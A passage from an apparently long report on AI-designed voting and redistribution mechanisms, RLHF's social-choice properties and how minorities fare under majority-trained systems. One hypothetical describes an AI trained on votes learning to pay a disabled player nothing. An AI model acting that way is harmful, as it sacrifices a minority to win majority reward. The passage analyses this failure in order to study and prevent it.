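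With real people, cooperation started at an average of 69.5 percent across all conditions. By the last round it had fallen to 42.8 percent on fixed networks, 57.0 percent with random recommendations and 61.2 percent with the grouping rule. Under the AI planner, which the team tested on 208 people in 13 groups, cooperation rose to 77.7 percent.

The AI planner used a strategy that the researchers had not seen in their data. It moved defectors into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators, and many of the defectors began to cooperate. Earlier work had recommended isolating defectors from cooperators. McKee and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that copied the planner's approach using only players' last choices and the round number, and it worked about as well in 14 new groups. The number of links did not explain the effect, because cooperation declined under two other planners,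 one that matched the AI's number of links without regard to who had cooperated and one that linked as many people as possible.

Agents who cared only about their earnings in the current round would always defect, so they could not have led the planner to this strategy. Defectors earned more than cooperators under the AI planner throughout the game, so short-term gain can't explain why people cooperated. The imitators captured people's habit of responding to cooperative neighbours, whatever its cause. They probably worked on new networks because the random recommendations had put people in many different neighbourhoods. A team that expects to train a mechanism on imitators would do well to collect some of its human data under random mechanisms, even though nobody intends to use them.

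Neither study trained its AI on votes or asked people to choose between mechanisms. Both are good evidence that simulated people can predict how much real people will contribute or cooperate, but a vote also depends on how people judge what happened to them.

### The AI Economist's taxes

The largest test of reward-seeking agents is the AI Economist's simulated economy. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, built a small two-dimensional world in which 4 or 10 agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. At the start of each of ten tax years, a planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue is then shared equally. An agent tries to raise its utility, a measure of how well off it is:

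$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta} - 1}{1 - \eta} - L$$

*C* is the agent's money, *L* is the work it has done, and *η* sets how quickly additional money loses its value.

Many features of a real economy emerged without anyone programming them. Agents who earned little from building became gatherers and sold their materials to the others. Rich agents learned to shift income between years to pay less tax. In the four-agent world, the product of equality and productivity was more than 12 percent higher under the planner's taxes than under the Saez formula, a leading formula from tax theory.

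The simulation also shows how past data can mislead. The Saez formula requires an elasticity, which measures how strongly incomes respond to the share of income that people keep after tax. A standard regression on the simulated tax records estimated it at about 0.87, but when the researchers tried many values, the formula gave the best results at about 3. Much of the gap came from trade. When high earners paid more tax, they bought fewer materials, so the gatherers earned less too. The regression missed this because it treated each agent's income as a response only to its own tax rate.

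The method of Zheng and colleagues only partly avoids the Lucas critique. They write that it does not suffer from the critique because the agents adapt to each new policy, but the agents' goal is an assumption, and a wrong goal leads to wrong adaptations. No simulated agent works out of pride, resents a tax as unfair or votes against the planner. The agents also had up to a billion training steps to find their best response to a tax, while real taxpayers may never find theirs.

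According to Tacchetti and colleagues, the resulting taxes took more than 50 percent of additional income at every level and up to 80 percent from people on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. Zheng and colleagues, however, describe low rates in some brackets, and the schedules varied between simulated worlds. The high rates are a warning sign, but they are weaker evidence against simulation because the revenue was shared equally. Poor agents could face a high rate on each additional coin and still receive more than they paid. In *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the study, the lowest-skilled agents did gain overall from taxes and payments combined.

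Testing the taxes with real people would be more informative than judging which ones look reasonable. Zheng and colleagues ran such a test for the 2020 version, and Tacchetti and colleagues call its results "somewhat equivocal". Zheng and colleagues say that their taxes are not ready for real economies and that future simulations need calibrating to real data. The two successful transfers to people came from much simpler games, where players made only one or two kinds of decision.

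### Language models as voters

A language model is an attractive substitute for voters because it can answer questions about proposals that nobody has tried. It can read a proposal in plain words and needs no new game. The best evidence on whether its answers match those of real voters comes from studies that compare them person by person.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used data from an online experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Its 267 participants made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models, all now several generations old, further on the choices of half the participants and on details such as their age, sex, education, location and political views. The models then predicted the other participants' choices from the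 same kinds of details alone.

The best model correctly predicted 76.7 percent of participants' choices between proposals, and most of the others predicted about 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models usually did better than a simple rule that left-wing participants prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing participants prefer Bolsonaro's. They also correctly predicted 65 to 77 percent of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which that rule can't predict.

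All six models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives and centrists, and college graduates more accurately than people without a college education. Three of the six were slightly better at predicting younger people. Gudiño-Rosero trained separate models on equal numbers from each group for these comparisons, so the gaps don't simply reflect a shortage of conservatives in the sample. A mechanism trained on such simulated voters would get a clearer signal about what educated liberals want than about what other people want.

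The predictions helped more with collective preferences. For each proposal, Gudiño-Rosero calculated the share of its pairings that it won. The shares from a random 5 percent of participants explained only about 30 percent of the variation in the shares from all 267. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining people raised this to about 75 percent. This is a large improvement, but 5 percent of 267 is 13 people, whose choices involve each proposal only about 13 times. With so little data, a simpler statistical method for smoothing out noise might also have helped a lot. The study also compared the results with the preferences of all the volunteers, not those of Brazil's population.

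In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) simulated a referendum. Language models represented communities in Chicago and Houston and voted on 27 transport policies, each combining a low, medium or high bus fare, sales tax and driver fee. They voted by approving exactly five policies, approving any number, and ranking up to five, and the top policies were much the same under all three methods. These policies were also broadly similar to a conventional transport model's recommendations, except that the simulated voters disliked taxes more.

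The comparison with the transport model is hard to interpret because the simulated voters had read that model's estimates before voting, which made some agreement likely. The dislike of taxes could be a real public attitude that the transport model leaves out, or a bias in the language models, and only a vote by residents could show which. Each community also had only one representative, so disagreements among neighbours could not affect the count.

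### Differences within a minority

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, compared simulated votes with real ones. They gave two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B, the profiles of thousands of Americans who had reported in a survey how they voted for president in 2012, 2016 or 2020. For 2020, both models predicted about 85 percent of individual votes correctly, and their estimates of the overall Democratic share were off by 3.1 and 1.4 points.

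The errors for some groups were much larger than the errors in the totals. Both models overestimated the Democratic share among Native American voters by almost 14 points. This is the least certain estimate because there were only 89 such voters, so the error amounts to about 12 votes. The errors for men and women are based on far more people. In all three elections, Claude predicted too few Democratic votes from men and too many from women, so the predicted gap between them was about three times the real one.

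Besides exaggerating differences between groups, a model can harm a minority by erasing differences among its members. Suppose 60 percent of a minority prefers mechanism A and 40 percent prefers B, and the model knows nothing about individual members except that they belong to the group. It will get the most individual votes right by predicting A for everyone. It will then be right 60 percent of the time, but the 40 percent who prefer B will be counted as preferring A.

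Qi and colleagues found almost exactly this when they gave Claude only a person's race, gender or education and asked 20 times how that person would vote. For each group, Claude gave the same answer all 20 times. This is the most direct evidence that simulated voters leave out a minority's views, although it comes from an extreme case in which Claude was given only one fact about the person. Qi and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Bisbee and colleagues, who gave ChatGPT fuller profiles and found that its answers matched average opinion but varied much less than real people's.

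Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer doesn't help. Even with full profiles, Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 percent of people, so its mistakes were consistent and did not cancel out. The vote models for HCRM and HCMD-zero avoid part of this problem because they produce probabilities. A 60 percent chance of voting for A counts as 0.6 of a vote, so the total still reflects how the minority is split, as long as the probabilities are right.

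Qi and colleagues also tried adding an instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community, but it roughly doubled Claude's error for Native American voters in 2020, from 12.4 to 25.8 points. Removing traits from the voter's profile had more effect. Without gender, Claude's largest error for men or women fell by 42 percent, and without education, its largest error for an education group fell by 64 percent. But without race, its estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters went from almost correct to 18.5 points too low. None of these changes to the profile significantly reduced the share of individual votes that Claude predicted correctly. The researchers could choose the better profile only because they had the real votes. A team that simulates a minority group because it has no data on that group would have no way to check which profile is better.

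### How many simulated people are enough

If simulated people were accurate, a system could consult a few of them whenever it had to answer a divisive question. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, worked out how to choose those few so that they represent everyone. Their standard is proportional. If there are *n* people and the system selects *k* answers, a group *S* has a claim to *ℓ* of them when

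$$|S| \ge \ell\,\frac{n}{k}$$

If 10 answers are selected, a group that makes up 20 percent of the population has a claim to two of them, but a 5 percent minority has no claim until 20 are selected. The claim also depends on how far the group agrees. If every member of a group with a claim to *ℓ* answers values the same unselected answer at a certain level or higher, at least *ℓ* of the selected answers must each be valued at least that highly by some member of the group.

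The method that meets this standard gives each person one unit of money to spend on answers, which cost *n*/*k* units each. At first, people pay only for answers they value very highly, but this threshold gradually falls. As soon as the people who value an answer above the threshold have enough money between them, they buy it and it joins the selection. A majority that has spent its money can't buy the remaining places.

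Kraiczy and colleagues prove that the simulated population can be far smaller than the real one, under their assumptions about how people's values are related. The number of simulated people needs to grow only with the logarithm of the real population, so a real population ten times as large requires a fixed number of additional simulated people.

The guarantee for real people weakens as the simulations of them become less faithful. The team's experiments used political questions and personal dilemmas from the internet forum Reddit, and tested only how well a few simulated people represented a larger simulated pool. If every simulated member of a minority gives the same answer, the method will give the minority the right number of places but fill them all with one opinion.

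### Agents that speak for a real person

Researchers can ask people for their views instead of guessing them from a profile. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that interview a person and then speak for that person in a group discussion.

The researchers developed the method on simulated people. In 1,000 discussions, agents drafted rules for governing swarms of AI systems, but they agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible point. The researchers therefore switched to a task that made conflict unavoidable, dividing a budget among four priorities for AI safety.

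In a further 5,947 simulated discussions, an agent's influence depended on its behaviour and language model as well as the views it represented. The final budget was closer to a person's wishes if their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, named exact figures or spoke later in the round. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least. Two people with equally strong views could therefore have unequal influence because their agents were set up differently.

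The main experiment involved 746 people, recruited to match the US population in age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each person went through three processes in random order. In one, the person joined the discussion directly, alongside four AI agents playing invented people. In another, an agent interviewed the person and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone, using that interview and four mock interviews with invented people.

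Most people preferred to take part themselves. On a ten-point scale, they rated direct participation 7.6, representation by an agent 6.9, and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82 percent of the gap in fairness. The 68 percent figure depends heavily on the measure of satisfaction used. The table gives each process's lead over the single AI in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings varied.

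| Measure | Lead of the agents | Lead of direct participation | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, rated during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Satisfaction, questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Fairness, questionnaire after each process | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The 68 percent figure comes from the most favourable of the three satisfaction measures. The fairness result is stronger, because the researchers found no reliable difference between being represented and taking part.

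People generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, and doubts about its accuracy explained almost none of the remaining gap in satisfaction. Some missed having control. One participant felt that their agent "was steamrolled", and people with less cooperative agents rated being represented more favorably relative to taking part. Others found it hard to keep up with the AI agents when speaking for themselves. The experiment did not include a discussion with other humans, but when participants were asked to imagine one, they split evenly between joining it and sending an agent.

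These ratings measure how people felt about the process. Nobody had to live under the budgets, and the other members of every group were invented, so the experiment can't show whether agents would lead a real group to a decision its members would vote for. Taking part also changed people's own preferred budgets, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after a direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent had spoken for them. An agent working from an interview argues for what the person thought beforehand, and the person isn't in the discussion to be persuaded by a good reply.

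## When the majority's choice fails a minority

Suppose a proposal would make 60 people better off by 1 unit each and 40 people worse off by 3 units each. If everyone votes for their own benefit, the proposal passes by 60 votes to 40, and the group as a whole loses 60 units. Training that rewards votes would push an AI towards proposals like this one.

A proposal that wins a share *p* of the votes lowers the group's total if the average loser loses more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times what the average winner gains. With 60 percent of the vote, the threshold is 1.5. HCRM won 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian rule, so the threshold was 1.2. Nobody measured how strongly the players felt, but if those who voted for the liberal egalitarian rule preferred it just over 20 percent more strongly than HCRM's supporters preferred HCRM, that rule was better for the players as a whole.

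Votes do carry some information about how much a proposal helps or hurts people, because people with little at stake vote less predictably. They carry less of it when people vote more reliably for what benefits them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, with one unit of benefit counted as one point of score, each of the 60 winners has a 73 percent chance of voting for the proposal and each of the 40 losers has a 5 percent chance, so the proposal gets about 46 votes and fails. If everyone responded three times as strongly to their own benefit, it would get about 57 votes and pass.

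### How much benefit a vote can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how large such losses can get. They use a measure from voting theory called distortion, which is the highest average benefit any choice could have given people divided by the average benefit of the choice a method makes, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means people may get, on average, only half the benefit they could have had.

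Their analysis assumes that each option gives each person a benefit between 0 and 1, and that people compare options according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own benefits multiplied by a number *β* as the scores. A higher *β* means that choices follow benefits more reliably. The number of people is unlimited, but each may make only one comparison, much as each player in HCRM's elections cast only one vote. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with many options, no method can then guarantee a distortion below

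$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), an alternative to RLHF, achieves exactly this minimum. It trains a model to do at least as well as any rival in head-to-head comparisons, instead of fitting a score and maximising it. RLHF does worse. If developers don't limit how far training can move the model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of *D*, and for large *β* it is at least about *β*, or twice the minimum.

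| *β* | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof of the minimum relies on a small minority with intense preferences. Suppose there are 10,000 people and *β* is 5. Option A gives 247 of them a benefit of 1, and every other option gives them nothing. The remaining 9,753 get nothing from A and 0.01 from each of the other options. Every option, including A, then wins half of its comparisons. A's total benefit is 247 and any other option's is about 98, but the votes would look the same if another option were the valuable one, so collecting more of them would not help identify A.

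RLHF can also favour a few people at the expense of almost everyone. Developers limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour, and Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with *β*. Suppose *β* is 10, and 9,998 of 10,000 people get a benefit of 1 from option C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B, while the other two benefit only from B. If nearly all comparisons involve C, RLHF scores B above A, because those two people's votes give B slightly more wins against C than A gets. If the original model hardly ever produces C, the limit keeps training from moving far towards C, and the model is trained to favour B over A, although A's average benefit is 500 times as large.

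These are worst cases, built to make a method fail, and methods may do much better on real populations. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues revisited the question in 2026 in a paper subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*. But a group can be badly served even when the average result is good. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that NLHF's guarantee covers the population as a whole and not the groups within it. They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group could have had 1.28 times as much benefit from a mix of coffees chosen for that group. Their own method, which can serve different groups differently, reduced this figure to 1.08. Different groups can be given different coffees or chatbot answers, but four people who share a fund need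 a single rule.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) list the down-weighting of minority groups among RLHF's known faults. They calculate how much better or worse each person fares under the trained system than under a coin toss between the options. A negative result means the system is worse than chance for that person, which an average across people cannot show.

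### The power to stop contributing

In the investment game, the minority had some protection that did not come from the voting rule. When endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2, the head player has a quarter of the votes but 62.5 percent of the coins. A head player who gets too little can stop contributing, as head players did under the mechanism trained on rational players.

A head player who contributes nothing keeps 10 coins, so the mechanism has to pay at least 10 to make contributing worthwhile. The head player's 10 coins become 16 in the fund, so paying back 10 leaves 6, or 2 for each tail player. In every round, this gain equals the full endowment of a tail player with 2 coins and a quarter of the endowment of one with 8. Since HCRM's vote formula counts payouts relative to endowment, keeping the head player contributing was worth the most votes where inequality was greatest.

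But the threat to stop contributing secures only the 10 coins the head player could have kept anyway. It doesn't entitle them to any of the other 6 coins their money produced.

Suppose the fund does not depend on contributions. In each round, 40 coins arrive from outside, and the four players keep their endowments of 10 coins. One player is disabled, and the AI can see which one. In the election, the AI's policy competes against an equal split, and the AI trains on the same vote formula as HCRM. The table shows what the AI would gain by taking coins from the disabled player and sharing them among the other three.

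| Paid to each of the three per round | Paid to the disabled player per round | Chance that the disabled player votes for the AI's mechanism | Expected votes out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 11 | 7 | 1.5% | 2.42 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.02% | 2.83 |
| 13.3 | 0 | almost 0% | 2.97 |

The AI would learn to pay the disabled player nothing. It would lose about half a vote by taking the first 3 coins per round, and almost nothing more by taking the other 7, because it would already have lost that player's vote. The disabled player has no contribution to withdraw, so nothing in the game discourages this. Distortion would not reveal a problem either if a coin were worth the same to everyone, since every row of the table pays out 40 coins.

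Many real voters would reject such a rule out of decency. HCRM's vote formula cannot account for this objection, but HCMD-zero's vote model could in principle learn it.

HCRM could not have singled out a player in this way, because its only inputs were endowments and contributions. That safeguard would disappear if the designers added an input for disability or neighbourhood. Many public decisions can exclude a minority without such an input. For example, a bus route without step-free stops excludes wheelchair users even if the same rules apply to every passenger.

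Koster and colleagues warn that their method may inherit the "tyranny of the majority" from other democratic procedures and could favour a majority's preferences over a minority's if people used it more generally. They consider the problem less acute in their game because they chose endowments to resemble real incomes, where "the disadvantaged inevitably outnumber the advantaged". In the preprint, they add that there are no straightforward solutions, though designers could build protections for particular groups into the reward.

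Their remark is fair about head and tail players, but it also means their elections never tested the hard case of a group that is both poor and outnumbered. Outside the game, the poorest tenth are a minority even where most people earn less than the average. The pilot data included 300 games with only one poor player, with endowments of 10, 9, 8 and 3, but the final elections included no groups with those endowments.

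### Pooled choices are not a majority vote

Developers who fit a single set of scores to people's choices among many options are not using majority rule, even if they think of the choices as votes. Suppose that 60 people rank three options in the order A, B, C and 40 people rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B and A to C, so A wins both pairwise votes. The Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule, gives an option 2 points for each first place and 1 point for each second place. A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40, so B wins.

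If people compare each pair equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks B first, as the Borda count does. The best-fitting scores are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. These scores predict that 58 percent of people would choose B over A, but only 40 percent do.

This happens because, at the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons. B wins 70 percent, because it gets 40 percent against A and 100 percent against C. C wins 20 percent. An option with a higher average win rate must get a higher score, so B scores above A. The resulting ranking is the same as the Borda count's. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) restated the result for RLHF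 in a paper on "hidden context", meaning facts that influence people's choices but that the reward model isn't given, such as who is choosing.

In this example the hidden Borda count helps the minority, because B is everybody's first or second choice, while 40 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count tends to select compromises that no group strongly objects to, and report the common criticism that it favours bland options over distinctive ones.

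This protection is fragile because it depends on C, an option that nobody ranks first. Without C, A wins by 60 to 40. If the options that people compare are drawn at random from a larger pool, B outscores A only when C makes up more than a fifth of that pool. In chatbot training, the model usually writes the options, so which group gets its way can depend on how often the model produces variants of an answer that nobody ranks first. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that near-copies of an answer can change the scores that standard training assigns to the others.

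When preparing the data, developers often ask several people about each pair and keep only the majority's answer, which can also reverse the result. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting scores to those answers ranks options by how many majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A now comes first. A developer who did this to remove noise would have let the 60 people decide the result instead of the 40.

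HCRM's elections avoided all this because each had only two options, so the one with the higher win rate was also the majority's choice. HCMD-zero lacked that protection because it pooled votes about many different games into one score.

### When the score contradicts everyone

A pooled score can rank two options in the opposite order from every voter. This can't happen if each option's score can be adjusted independently. But practical reward models calculate scores from an option's features, using the same weights for every option, so changing a weight to fit one comparison affects the others.

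In one example of how this can go wrong, the head player in the investment game starts with 10 coins and the other three players start with 2 each. Three mechanisms would pay the head player 0, 11 or 22 coins for contributing everything. If the payment is 0, the head player contributes nothing and keeps the 10 coins.

| Offered to head player | Head player ends with | Each tail player ends with |
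|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 11 | 11 | 4.9 |
| 22 | 22 | 1.2 |

All four players prefer an offer of 11 to an offer of 0. The three tail players also prefer either of those to an offer of 22. Suppose the vote model has only one weight, for coins offered to the head player. Its score can rise or fall with the offer, but cannot rise and then fall. The best fit is a negative weight, because that accounts for the tail players' strong majority against 22. The model therefore scores 0 above 11 and predicts that 54 percent of players would choose 0 over 11, when nobody would. An AI trained on this score would pay the head player nothing and leave everyone worse off than with an offer of 11.

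This model is obviously too crude for the voters it describes. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove a more troubling theorem in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), because it covers cases in which a weighted sum would fit each person's preferences perfectly well and the trouble arises only when training pools them. For Bradley–Terry training and a broad family of similar methods, there are populations in which everyone prefers one option but the learned score favours the other. They explain that the fit gives priority to comparisons that are numerous or involve large differences in features, so a unanimous choice between two similar options can be overridden.

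In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer models than weighted sums. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy also showed that giving some comparisons more weight in training can restore agreement with unanimous choices. The same correction can enforce pairwise majority consistency, the condition that the scores for A, B and C violated. It requires the scores to follow the majority's ranking whenever the majorities on all pairs fit into one ranking.

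HCMD-zero's vote model is a weighted sum, so the theorem by Ge and colleagues covers it. The theorem shows that such a model can contradict all of its voters, but does not establish how often this happens. Some of the model's weights were for contributions, so it could have accounted for the damage from a head player's withdrawal, which the one-weight model could not.

### From a narrow majority to a single outcome

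Suppose that 55 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, and that a chatbot initially gives each answer half the time. The Bradley–Terry formula puts A ahead by 0.2 points, a fair record of a narrow majority. Training then changes how often the model gives each answer *y*:

$$\text{new frequency}(y) \propto \text{old frequency}(y)\times e^{\lambda\, r(y)}$$

Here *r* is the score, and *λ* is how hard the developers push the model towards high scores.

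| *λ* | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 73% | 27% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% |
| 20 | 98% | 2% |

At *λ* = 1, the answers match the split in opinion. At *λ* = 20, B appears about one time in fifty, although 45 percent of people still prefer it and the scores have not changed. Halpern and colleagues call this preference collapse, in which optimisation amplifies majority views and reduces the variety of a model's responses.

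Training produces a single mechanism for dividing money, HCRM, which is then used for every group, including those that would have preferred its rival, the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal groups, most players voted for that rule, but a government that adopted the overall winner for everyone would impose HCRM on them too.

A group with one fund needs one rule, so some uniformity is unavoidable. Groups with separate funds could use different rules, and uniformity across them comes from the training and the decision to use its result everywhere.

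### Losing some votes and losing all of them

In a hypothetical community of 100 people, 100 decisions each pass by 60 votes to 40. Each time, every supporter gains 1 unit and every opponent loses 1. If chance determines who is in the minority each time, a typical person wins about 60 decisions and loses about 40, for a net gain of about 20 units, and only about 2 people in 100 end up worse off. If the same 40 people lose every time, they each lose 100 units while the other 60 each gain 100.

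The two communities have identical vote counts and total benefits, so an AI rewarded for either would score the same in both. Telling the communities apart requires tracking individuals from one decision to the next. Neither DeepMind experiment did this, since training treated each pair of games as a separate election. Head and tail players kept those roles throughout a session.

Minorities are also better protected when their membership changes from one decision to the next, because people who expect to be in the minority later have a reason to be moderate while they are in the majority. A majority that never expects to lose doesn't have this reason, and the people it always outvotes have nothing to offer others in exchange for support.

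### Who gets to vote

Some people lose out because they are never asked to vote. Koster and colleagues recruited HCRM's voters from two crowdsourcing websites, which excluded people who had no internet access or didn't use those sites.

The session's rules excluded more people. Players had two minutes for most screens and four for the vote, and anyone who ran out of time twice was removed. The researchers left games with missing data out of their analysis of the main elections, so when one player was removed, the other three players' votes weren't counted either. These rules are sensible for an online experiment, but slow readers, people with poor connections and people looking after a child are probably more likely to be removed.

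Nobody can check whether this happened. To protect participants' privacy, the team recorded no personal information, so the data show how head players voted but not how disabled people or members of an ethnic minority did. Even with that information, many minority groups would have been too small for a reliable estimate.

A vote also leaves out people who are affected by a decision but are outside the group that makes it. The investment game had no such people, because the four players received everything the fund produced. Real proposals often harm neighbours, children or people not yet born, and a reward based on members' votes gives that harm no weight unless the voters care about it.

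### The case for majority rule

Majority rule still has good arguments in its favour. In 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May proved that it is the only rule for deciding between two options that meets four conditions. The rule must always give a result, even if it is a tie. It must treat all voters alike and both options alike. And if the options are tied and one voter moves towards one of them, that option must win.

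May's theorem applies directly to a vote between HCRM and one rival. Protecting a minority in such a vote, without leaving the result to chance, requires giving up one of the theorem's conditions. A two-thirds requirement favours the existing rule over the proposed one, and a veto for head players treats voters unequally. The theorem does not cover the pooled scores that come from comparing many options, or direct choices among three or more, where majorities can form a cycle. Its conditions also don't account for strength of preference, so it does not justify a vote in which 60 people gain 1 unit each and 40 lose 3 each.

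Equal weight is a mathematical condition, but there is also a moral argument for it. When people have to live under one rule, somebody will be overruled, and majority rule keeps that group to at most half of them. If every change needed unanimous consent, any one person could preserve an unfair arrangement. In the investment game, for example, a head player could hold out for the libertarian rule. Counting votes equally also avoids having to measure how much each person cares, which is hard when people can gain by exaggerating. The argument is strongest when people have similar amounts at stake, or when nobody knows which side has more. If supporters and opponents care equally on average, the majority's choice also produces the larger total benefit. The argument is weak when most people would lose almost nothing from a proposal and a few would lose a great deal, as with the disabled player's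 10 coins.

The remaining argument is that majorities are often right. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published what is now called the jury theorem. Suppose a question has a correct answer and each voter independently has a 60 percent chance of finding it. The majority in a group of 11 will be right about 75 percent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98 percent. If each voter has only a 40 percent chance, the majority in a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

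Whether a mechanism makes the fund grow is a question of this kind, but how to divide the fund is not. When players vote for their own earnings, each answers a separate question, so even perfectly accurate votes show only which mechanism gives higher earnings to more players. The theorem also requires independent judgements, and four players who have just played a game together don't judge independently. HCRM's simulated votes are an extreme case because they all came from one formula, so adding more votes could not cancel out a mistake in it.

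## How voters can steer the training

Counting votes makes sense only if people vote for what they prefer. In a single majority-rule election between two mechanisms, they have no reason to do otherwise. An extra vote for a mechanism can never make it lose, so voting against your own preference either makes the result worse for you or changes nothing. This no longer holds when the ballot has a third option, or when the votes also train the AI's next proposal.

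### A third option

In the earlier example, 60 people rank three options in the order A, B, C and 40 people rank them B, C, A. B wins the Borda count with 140 points to A's 120. If 21 of the 60 put B last, although they prefer it to C, B drops to 119 points, C rises to 61, and A wins with 120. Those 21 voters get their first choice by misreporting how they rank the other two options.

A different voting rule would not solve the problem. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that leave nothing to chance, let voters rank the options in any order, and allow any of at least three options to win. Under every such rule, there are situations in which a voter gets a better result by misreporting their preferences. The only exception is a dictatorship, where the same person's first choice always wins. The theorem does not establish how often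 these situations arise, or whether voters know enough about each other to exploit them.

Bradley–Terry training has the same weakness because, when people compare every pair equally often, it ranks options in the same order as the Borda count. A's supporters can help A by voting for C over B, a comparison that doesn't involve A.

### What the lottery protected

In the Democratic AI study's lottery for the final rounds, each vote added 25 percentage points to the chance of the option it supported, whatever the other three players did. Drawing one of the four ballots at random and following it would give the same chances. Voting theorists call this method random ballot or random dictatorship.

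Koster and colleagues write that the lottery left no opportunity to vote strategically. This is true of a single election, though a majority vote between two mechanisms would also have left none. The lottery's main advantage was that every vote counted, whereas under majority rule a player's vote changes nothing when the other three agree. Its protection against strategic voting would matter more on a longer ballot. With five mechanisms to choose from, each player would still control 25 percentage points of the probability, and could do no better than to give them all to their favourite. Gibbard showed in 1977 that with more than two options, and any preferences allowed, random ballots (possibly with unequal weights) are the only methods that give voters no reason to misstate their preferences and always select an option that everyone ranks first. The drawback is that a mechanism with one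 supporter in four governs the group a quarter of the time.

HCMD-zero used a majority vote instead. Both training games ran under the same mechanism, so players lost nothing by voting dishonestly. But they believed the mechanism changed between games, which gave them an apparent reason to vote honestly.

### Rejecting a good offer to get a better one

Once votes train the AI that writes later proposals, a vote also teaches the AI what it takes to win that voter's support.

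Suppose one of four players gets 10 coins under the existing rule, and the AI proposes a rule that would pay them 12. The other three will vote for the proposal, and the group uses the lottery. If this player also votes for it, the AI learns that 12 coins are enough and proposes the same rule next time. If this player votes against it, training raises the next offer to 16 coins to win the missing vote, and the player accepts.

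| First vote | Expected coins after first election | Coins after second election | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the proposal | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Against the proposal | 11.5 | 16 | 27.5 |

The player prefers 12 coins to 10 but does better by voting for 10. The lottery doesn't prevent this false vote, which costs the player only half a coin because it moves 25 percentage points of probability between two payments that differ by 2 coins. Under majority rule the false vote would cost nothing, since the other three votes would carry the proposal anyway.

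The example gives one player a lot of influence. Suppose instead that the AI trains on 1,656 votes, as HCMD-zero did, and that the offer rises in proportion to the share of people who reject it, up to the full 4 coins if everyone does. A lone player's false vote then adds about 0.002 coins to each later payment, and would take more than 200 elections to repay its cost. If 100 people coordinate, they add 0.24 coins to each payment and each of them comes out ahead by the third later election, so steering the training is mainly a strategy for organised groups.

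The rejection also has to look like an attempt to get a better offer. A voter who rejects every offer may teach the AI to stop spending coins on them, as it did with the disabled player in the earlier example.

Steering the training would not have helped the players in DeepMind's experiments. Balaguer and colleagues recruited new groups for every training cycle, and Koster and colleagues used exclusion lists to stop people from taking part twice, though they could not be certain that nobody did. A strategic voter would have accepted a worse result in their own game for the benefit of strangers. One-off participation is a much better defence against steering than the lottery, but a town or company can't use it if the AI is meant to learn from the same people who will live under its proposals.

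### Holding back coins

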